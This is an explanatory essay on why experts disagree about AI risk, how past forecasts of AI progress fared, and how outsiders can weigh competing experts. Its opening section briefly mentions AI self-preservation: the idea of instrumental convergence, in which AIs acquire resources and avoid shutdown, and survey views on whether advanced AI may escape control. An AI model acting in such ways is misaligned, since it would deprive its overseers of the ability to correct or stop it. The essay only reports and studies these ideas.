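Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they behave badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

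Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AIs with very different goals will do some of the same things to achieve them, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The strength of this link varied between ideas. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

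Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, just as believers have more reason to study the philosophy of religion. The safety researchers alone may account for much of the pattern, because they knew the concepts and were far more worried than everyone else. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

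The correlation is also modest. It was −0.23 for instrumental convergence, so familiarity with that concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. Only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% of them who thought we can always turn AI off were about four people.

Field's survey included an experiment that could help separate the two readings. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. If ignorance keeps concern low, the warnings should have raised it. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against Field's reading, because people learn very little from a text that takes less than five minutes to read, and only 87 respondents got that far, or about 22 per text.

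The 2023 collaboration is better evidence that ignorance doesn't fully explain scepticism. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain instrumental convergence, yet their median estimate was only 0.12%. But the organizers had chosen them because they had already taken part in one long debate and ended it with low estimates, so the group may have excluded people whom the arguments could persuade. To find out whether knowledge raises concern, somebody would have to teach the subject to a random half of a large group of AI researchers and compare the two halves months later.

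Experts who agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about what the danger is, so Field's clusters don't mean that the whole profession has split into two camps. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the concentration of power at 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%.

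### Why the disagreement survives

Some of the gap in the 2023 study was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (medians of 90% for sceptics and 88% for the worried). But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years, and included a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%.

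This near-agreement is partly due to the broader set of outcomes, and nobody has a track record with thousand-year forecasts. Still, it shows that these sceptics don't think advanced AI is harmless. One of them said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

Different starting assumptions can keep people apart even when they agree about every piece of evidence. Aumann's proof that rational people can't keep disagreeing applies only if they start from the same probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that this condition is doubtful in practice. Suppose that one person starts at 25% and another at 0.1%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies both people's odds by ten:

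| Evidence | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 |
| Ten times likelier if catastrophe is coming | 77% | 1% | 76 |
| Ten times likelier if it isn't | 3.2% | 0.01% | 3.2 |

Alarming evidence triples the gap between the two, even though they agree completely about what the evidence means. Reassuring evidence closes most of the gap, mainly because the worried person changes their mind. So if a debate fails to produce agreement, neither side is necessarily ignoring the evidence. The gap can also narrow without the two sides starting to reason alike.

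Starting assumptions often depend on what people compare AI with. The sceptics tended to compare it with other historical changes, which have mostly been slow and have never come close to killing everybody. The worried group compared it with the arrival of humans, who drove many large mammals to extinction on most continents. Both comparisons are based on real events, but history doesn't show which one AI resembles more. The choice seems to affect forecasts. One worried participant lowered his estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared.

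The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. The worried participants gave weight to multi-step theoretical reasoning, but the sceptics doubted that such reasoning predicts the future well and wanted to see AI behave dangerously before they would be convinced. Because the groups disagree about what counts as evidence, a debate based mainly on theoretical arguments will tend not to persuade the sceptics.

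These differences matter more because the evidence is weak, and strong enough evidence would overwhelm them. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. It gives the example of a die where one face certainly has a star and three others might. One person may say the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, and another that it could be as high as four in six. Both are right, and discussion won't bring them closer until someone looks at the hidden faces. Past accuracy doesn't settle whom to believe either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between the tournament participants' short-range accuracy and their views on existential risk.

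Loyalty to a group is harder to test. Each side's most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If several leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, the worried group's median would fall to 6%, but the sceptics' median would not change. Forecasters might respond this way out of loyalty or a reluctance to differ from their friends, but they might also reasonably infer that people they trust changed their minds because they learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely but acknowledge that their data can't separate the two.

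Field's results don't settle the matter either. Respondents who wanted AI companies to build human-level AI soon were more likely to say that we can always turn it off. Their wishes may have shaped their judgement, or they may have been more willing to build it because they believed it could be reliably turned off.

Together, the studies suggest that misunderstanding and short-range expectations are minor causes of the disagreement, at least among people who have debated it at length, and they show that timing is a substantial one. They don't show how much of the rest comes from starting assumptions, comparison classes or loyalty, because each of these would leave the two groups understanding each other but not changing their views. Researchers could test for loyalty by showing participants the same new finding and randomly varying whether it comes from a superforecaster or an alignment researcher.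 If the source mattered much more than the content, shared evidence would be unlikely to bring the groups together.

It isn't unusual for opponents to work together and still disagree. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, published in 2026, asked scholars who had completed such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. The most common outcome was a better understanding of the problem and no clear winner. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, since the sample excluded scholars whose collaborations collapsed. Scholars in these projects can often run an experiment together to see whose prediction fails. The AI forecasters couldn't do that for a catastrophe in 2100, and their closest substitute is the list of crux questions that resolve by 2030.

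## How well have expert forecasts of AI progress done so far?

Some forecasts of AI progress over a few years can now be checked against what happened. Since 2021, researchers have collected enough of them to compare experts, superforecasters and simple rules on the same questions. Most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Their record on AI's effects outside the laboratory is more mixed.

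### Early predictions

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would be able to pass as human in about 30% of short conversations. Since then, predictions for when human-level AI will arrive have ranged from very soon to never. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The most common dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They found no evidence for the joke that people always expect AI to arrive just before they die.

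If forecasters keep predicting human-level AI "in 20 years", the early ones must have been wrong. AI Impacts notes that older and newer predictions had a fairly similar spread, which is weak evidence that people weren't learning much from events. But Armstrong and Sotala's database mostly contains predictions from people who chose to publish a date. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most of them apparently thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but the database counted the whole survey as one prediction.

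Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their data had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column for whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on something else, such as a model or an argument. As a result, they counted at least five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

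In Armstrong's comparison, 54% of predictions by people working on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, and 8% were for more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%. The data are sparse, but they fit the idea that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, began a contest to predict AI's best scores on four benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems). Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters predicted it would reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions up to postgraduate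 level, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%.

The forecasters had considered both results very unlikely. Progress was also somewhat faster than predicted on a video benchmark, but slower on a test of whether AI can recognise images altered to fool it.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day of the deadline. Had Google waited a day, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic. Their forecast for June 2023 would still have been too low, because they predicted 21% and the score by then was 69.6%.

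Lack of effort doesn't explain the miss. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. They gave about a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3%, a score AI reached four years early. Steinhardt himself had been surprised that the Hypermind forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025.

A reader of his report suggested that forecasters should have looked at how fast scores rise on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That base rate would at least have justified a much wider forecast range for MATH.

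Steinhardt's own published forecasts for the second year were good. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but were far too low on MMLU for the second year running, although Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median looked too low.

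He also judged that the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had done better than its superforecasters. That judgement was provisional, because the tournament asked about 2024 and he had to use newer Metaculus forecasts in place of the real results. He had previously thought, based on hallway conversations, that experts were worse than professional forecasters at predicting benchmarks. He now guessed that experts do better when they write down probabilities and have some incentive to be right.

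Experts may also hear about new results sooner. Minerva came out just as the first tournament forecasts were due, and some superforecasters seem to have missed it. The superforecasters' first forecasts for 2024 put the 95th percentile for the MATH score at 55%, barely above what AI had already reached. One participant in both contests wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before it was public. Early access to results can help an expert predict next year's scores well without making them any better at predicting the next decade.

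### The first results from the 2022 tournament

The tournament that brought experts and superforecasters together to debate existential risk also asked many short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has so far scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on benchmarks or in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI reached gold-medal level in the Olympiad in July 2025. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

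| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, someone who began by trusting both groups equally should then favour the experts on AI by 3.7 to 1. All four results depended on rapid improvement in language models, so they weren't independent and their ratios can't simply be multiplied, which would give about 65 to 1. The right figure is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

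By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Across all questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

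Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So training and forecasting skill were each useful, and to a similar degree.

Individual participants still failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The medians of their forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

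The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, that didn't happen in those three years. If a forecaster gives such an event a 3% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.0009, while the rule, which gives it 0%, gets a perfect 0. If it does happen, the rule gets the worst possible score, 1. A short test without any disasters therefore favours the rule, even though it can never predict a disaster and would also have missed AI's olympiad gold.

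### Does short-range accuracy show whom to believe about the long term?

The correlations between tournament participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-range accuracy therefore gave outsiders no reason to side with the forecasters who were worried about AI or with those who were calm.

Either the worried or the sceptical could still be more likely to be right, even though this test doesn't distinguish between them. There are several possible reasons why it doesn't.

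*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that XPT participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. The early results therefore did little to show which side was right about risk.

Another possible reason is luck. Thirty-eight questions are few, and a person's score on them is only a rough measure of skill. This makes any real correlation look smaller:

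observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

If skill accounted for 30% of the variation, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.14. With 169 participants, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant. So the study could easily have missed a modest correlation, but it would probably have found a strong one.

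The third possibility is that skill at short-range forecasting doesn't carry over to longer-range questions. Knowing which companies are about to release a model helps forecasters predict next year's benchmark scores, but it probably doesn't help them predict whether people could control an AI much smarter than themselves.

In this tournament, people at every level of accuracy had similar views on long-term risk. This undermines the common arguments that sceptics don't understand AI and that people who worry about it are bad forecasters.

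More questions will resolve in 2030, and some will provide much stronger evidence about which group forecasts better if the answer is yes than if it is no. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91).

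### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In one survey, forecasters didn't underestimate AI benchmark scores by much. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' forecasts.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
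| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median FrontierMath forecast nearly matched the final result, partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it scored about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were well below the final result and those made afterwards were somewhat above it, so the errors cancelled out in the overall median.

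Respondents overestimated progress only on SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in the benchmark may partly explain why. Epoch AI doubted this at first because earlier checks had suggested that only 5–10% of the problems were faulty. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, at least 59.4% of which had tests that reject correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, so an AI that solved every problem correctly could score only about 84%.

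The respondents' ranges were also fairly well calibrated. Between 111 and 149 people gave a usable 80% range for each numerical question, and on the five benchmarks, 70–87% of these ranges contained the true value. Cost forecasts for energy technology have done much worse. However, the results all came from a single year, so they are not independent.

Respondents' revenue forecasts were much less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges included the actual figure. The starting figure in the survey, $4.7 billion, was a few months out of date. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the doubling or tripling in a year that many expected would have brought revenue to at most $19.2 billion, whereas it actually grew about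 4.8-fold.

By contrast, they overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it.)

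AI Digest recruited these respondents mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of AI experts. About 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far earlier than AI researchers generally do. They may have predicted 2025 well because they follow AI closely, or because they always expect fast progress and 2025 happened to be a fast year.

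The survey can't settle the dispute about when AGI will arrive. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, has so far underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

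Experts had expected AI to take five years to reach that score, but the score is weaker evidence of programming ability than it seems. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three. With 15 problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The forecasters were still wrong about the score, since the question will resolve at 33% or more, but their forecast of how good AI would be at programming may have been off by less than five years.

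LEAP's respondents also predicted the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% success on METR's test by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos.

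The experts' median forecast implied that the length of task AI could complete would double about every seven months, half its recent rate. Even at that slower rate, AI would have passed 3.4 hours within about a month of METR's May result. But METR did not consider its figures from June robust, so we can't yet say how far off the forecasts were.

The panel has also forecast harder achievements. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous unsolved questions in mathematics, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems. If mathematicians accept it as a solution, it will have come 14 years before the deadline. That would suggest that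 experts expected it too late, though it wouldn't make 60% a bad forecast of whether it would happen by 2040.

The broadest recent comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and reached a similar conclusion. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd, who writes about AGI, found that his own forecasts were also too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and he thought only slightly, since what they predicted for six months ahead usually happened within 6 to 18 months.

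Something forecast to take 6 months that takes 18 is only a year late, but it has taken three times as long as predicted. If the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, something a company leader predicts in three years could take nine. Todd's test also covers a period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have done well.

### Biology tests and a laboratory trial

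In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters when an AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected it after 2030, but further testing showed that a model released in April 2025 had already done it. High test scores don't always translate into practical help, however.

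According to Epoch AI, the study shows that forecasters drastically underestimated "uplift", or how much AI helps someone do a task they couldn't otherwise do. But a written test of an AI's knowledge doesn't measure whether a beginner can use that knowledge in a laboratory.

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks needed to produce a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core series of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

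So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the range was roughly 0.7 to 2.6, so AI may not have helped at all. Participants used models from mid-2025, and there is no comparable trial of the much stronger models of 2026.

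Forecasters can therefore have been far too cautious about the virology test and still be roughly right about the danger from beginners. Many of the experts had said that an AI with those test scores would make a deliberate or accidental man-made pandemic several times more likely. The trial is a reason to doubt that the scores alone justify such a large increase, although it doesn't show how much AI helps trained people.

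### When experts expected too much

Some AI experts have overestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would be better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025, US hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

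Hinton had combined a forecast about what AI could do with one about radiologists' jobs. AI did become very good at finding certain diseases in scans. But radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and perform procedures, and hospitals, regulators and insurers usually want a doctor to take responsibility for the result. Hospitals may also order more scans when each one can be read faster. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks gave him no special insight into these influences on employment.

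His prediction is famous because it failed so clearly, so it can't show how often experts make this mistake. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it made many predictions. The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. *AI 2027* overestimated progress, although most other forecasters in this period underestimated it.

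The group's staff nevertheless did well in the AI Digest survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did best, compared with other respondents, on Cybench and public concern about AI, and worst on software and machine-learning benchmarks, where they overestimated progress.

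### Do experts underrate test scores and overrate real-world effects?

These results suggest that forecasters underestimate AI's progress on tests and overestimate it elsewhere. An analysis of 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress supports this (Open Philanthropy, 2023). If forecasts are unbiased, the true value should be above the median forecast about as often as below it. This was true across all the questions together, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark results and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the value of technology companies, but by no more than chance could explain.

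The analysis gives reasons to be careful with this pattern. Some of the questions about computing power were about supercomputers used for scientific simulations, not AI. The number of papers in a given half-year depends heavily on when conferences are held. Most of the questions resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or very soon afterwards, when few businesses used such systems.

Newer evidence on revenue and training costs contradicts the pattern. AI companies' revenue in 2025 was nearly double what the AI Digest respondents predicted, even though those respondents were unusually optimistic about AI. Some participants in the 2022 tournament argued that the most expensive training run would still cost less than $40 million in 2024, because costs had been stable at around $10 million for years. Sam Altman later said that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had cost more than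 $100 million.

A better explanation may be that forecasters underestimate whatever AI companies can improve directly and overestimate changes that depend on other people. Companies can train their models for a benchmark, spend more on computing power and sell more subscriptions. They have much less control over how hospitals employ radiologists, whether a beginner can grow cells, or what voters worry about. This explanation fits most of the results here, but I chose it after seeing them, so it needs testing on new forecasts.

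Researchers also have far more data on benchmarks than on real-world effects. A forecaster can extend a line through several years of test scores, but often has only one or two figures for how AI affects a profession. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why forecasts of real-world effects were worse, and recommends collecting more data on those effects. Sarma and colleagues propose holding frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and tracking how accurate each kind of forecaster is. If these tournaments included questions about employment, company accounts and laboratory trials as well as test scores, they could show whether experts who predict benchmarks well also predict real-world effects well.

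## How can an outsider decide which expert to believe?

Forecasting tournaments may eventually show which experts to trust about AI, but voters, investors and ministers often have to choose sooner. Most of them have to judge the experts because they can't judge the technical arguments. *Experts* (Goldman 2001), the paper most later philosophers start from, lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the arguments the experts exchange, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. All five are weaker evidence when the dispute is about a technology nobody has built.

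### Arguments and credentials

A novice can rarely check a technical argument directly, because only specialists can tell whether most of its premises are true. Goldman suggested watching the debate instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warned that quick, smooth replies are weak evidence of expertise, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well.

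Deciding which expert to believe is harder when a technology hasn't been built, because its supporters can answer an objection by changing the design. When Smalley said that molecular assemblers would need too many fingers, Drexler replied that the assemblers he proposed had no fingers. An outsider would have seen two confident scientists answering each other promptly, and could not have checked their answers against a working machine.

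A novice can at least check whether an expert's probabilities fit together. If the chance of an event is *f* each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, if it stays constant, adds up to 63% over a century. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, note that some people average the yearly risks instead and conclude that the risk for the century is also 1%. An expert who gives 1% for both the year and the century needs to explain why the danger will fall so steeply, though even consistent figures can be wrong.

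An outsider can check credentials more easily than arguments. Alvin Goldman treated a degree as a kind of agreement among earlier experts that someone has mastered their methods. That helps a novice tell a physicist from a crank, but it seldom helps them choose between two physicists who disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, for example, shared the 2018 Turing Award but disagree about whether AI threatens human survival. Examiners also can't certify anyone's knowledge of a machine that doesn't exist.

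In *Technology path dependence and evaluating expertise*, an online dialogue about judging new technologies, one participant calls a credential "barely a cue to look closer". He prefers to ask what experience or data went into an expert's estimate. Someone who says that a new reactor's heat exchangers will be too expensive may have asked manufacturers for prices, estimated the cost from the materials, or guessed. A novice can ask which it was without knowing anything about heat exchangers.

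### Ten supporters who count as one

Goldman's second kind of evidence, agreement among further experts, depends on how they came to agree. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a novice has taken the guru's opinion into account, a follower's agreement adds nothing. In general, if X has already endorsed a claim, Y's endorsement multiplies the odds that it is true by:

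P(Y agrees, given that X endorses it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X endorses it and it is false)

If expert Y repeats everything expert X says, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. The same is true if Y repeats X 80% of the time, provided that Y is as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a proposed design will work, and each expert who judges for herself endorses 80% of the designs that work and 40% of those that don't. Her endorsement then doubles the odds (80% ÷ 40%), and her rejection divides them by three (20% ÷ 60%).

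| Opinions | Odds that it works | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One leader in favour | 2 | 67% |
| The leader and nine followers who copy him | 2 | 67% |
| Ten independent experts in favour | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| The leader and nine copiers in favour, three independent experts against | 0.07 | 7% |

In the last row, experts favor the design ten to three, but it will probably fail. Followers add some evidence if they check the leader's work. If a follower repeats 90% of the leader's correct endorsements but only 60% of the mistaken ones, the follower's endorsement multiplies the odds that the design will work by 1.5.

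In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a leader whose followers compared several candidates' records before choosing him. His large following is some evidence that he is reliable, even if they never question him again.

A novice also has to find out which experts are copying others. Levy points out that some dependence is healthy, since scientists have to rely on one another, and that judging how much is healthy in a given field takes expertise in it. Climate contrarians exploit this difficulty by dismissing the consensus as groupthink. Levy concludes that Goldman's kinds of evidence help people extend their trust from good sources to new ones, but can't help someone who starts out trusting the wrong sources.

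With speculative technology, a few early writers often supply the arguments that everyone else repeats. A reader can ask whether a supporter has found a new argument, run a separate experiment or seriously tried to refute the original case.

### Interests

Goldman cited a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs to illustrate how interests can affect experts' conclusions. In that study, 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

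A rough calculation shows what this does to a company's praise. Suppose that the non-profit studies were right, that companies tested equally good drugs, and that companies never condemned a good one. Out of 100 drugs, 38 would be bad. Company studies would condemn five of them and praise the other 95 drugs, of which 33 would be bad. Praise from a company would then lower the chance that a drug is bad only from 38% to 35%, while criticism from a company would settle the matter. (Companies may in fact have chosen better drugs to test, which would make their praise more informative than this.)

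Comparing experts who have a stake in a technology with those who don't is harder when the machine doesn't exist yet, because most of the people who know the details are trying to build it, and there may be no disinterested group. Goldman also worried about bias that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and a novice who asked a second researcher would then hear the same exaggeration.

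### Track records and Tetlock's study

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. For example, almost nobody can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something about the subject. A novice can then also place some trust in people whom that expert has trained.

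A forecast about a machine that is decades away can't be checked this way in time, and we have seen that accuracy on short-range questions did not show who was right about long-term AI risk. Knowing which kinds of expert tend to forecast well is still useful.

The largest study of expert predictions is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and asked them for predictions inside and outside their specialities, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose strength, keep its position or gain strength, and the expert divided ten points among them, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*. Each prediction therefore contained three probabilities, which probably explains why some accounts give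 about 28,000 predictions and others more than 82,000.

In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock wrote that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule of predicting more of the same, while formal statistical models beat everyone. They said that once a forecaster knows as much about politics and economics as an attentive reader of good newspapers, the value that PhDs, professorships and Nobel Prizes add on those questions is "not zero but it is disconcertingly close to zero".

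The experts' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their qualifications, politics or access to secret information. Tetlock described two styles, using names borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea to many subjects, were unusually confident, and often called things certain or impossible. "Foxes" drew on many ideas and sources and were less confident. Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better and sometimes beat the simple rule.

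Tetlock found that experts in demand "were more overconfident than their colleagues", as quoted in The New Atlantis. Louis Menand, in a review of Tetlock's book quoted in Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, wrote that better-known experts also tended to make less reliable predictions. Journalists may prefer people who make bold claims, or fame may make people bolder. Either way, the experts the public hears most often are not a representative sample.

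The study has limits. Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get their cooperation, so their reputations were not at stake, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) notes that he did not design the study to bring out their best performance. It also covered politics and economics, which have few reliable laws. The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs, arguing that in economics a few basic principles are more useful than trying to capture every complication. In physics, an extreme hedgehog who rejects every perpetual-motion machine because of one law has been right every time. A reader should therefore be more suspicious of a single big idea about how societies will respond to a technology than of one that is a well-tested law of nature.

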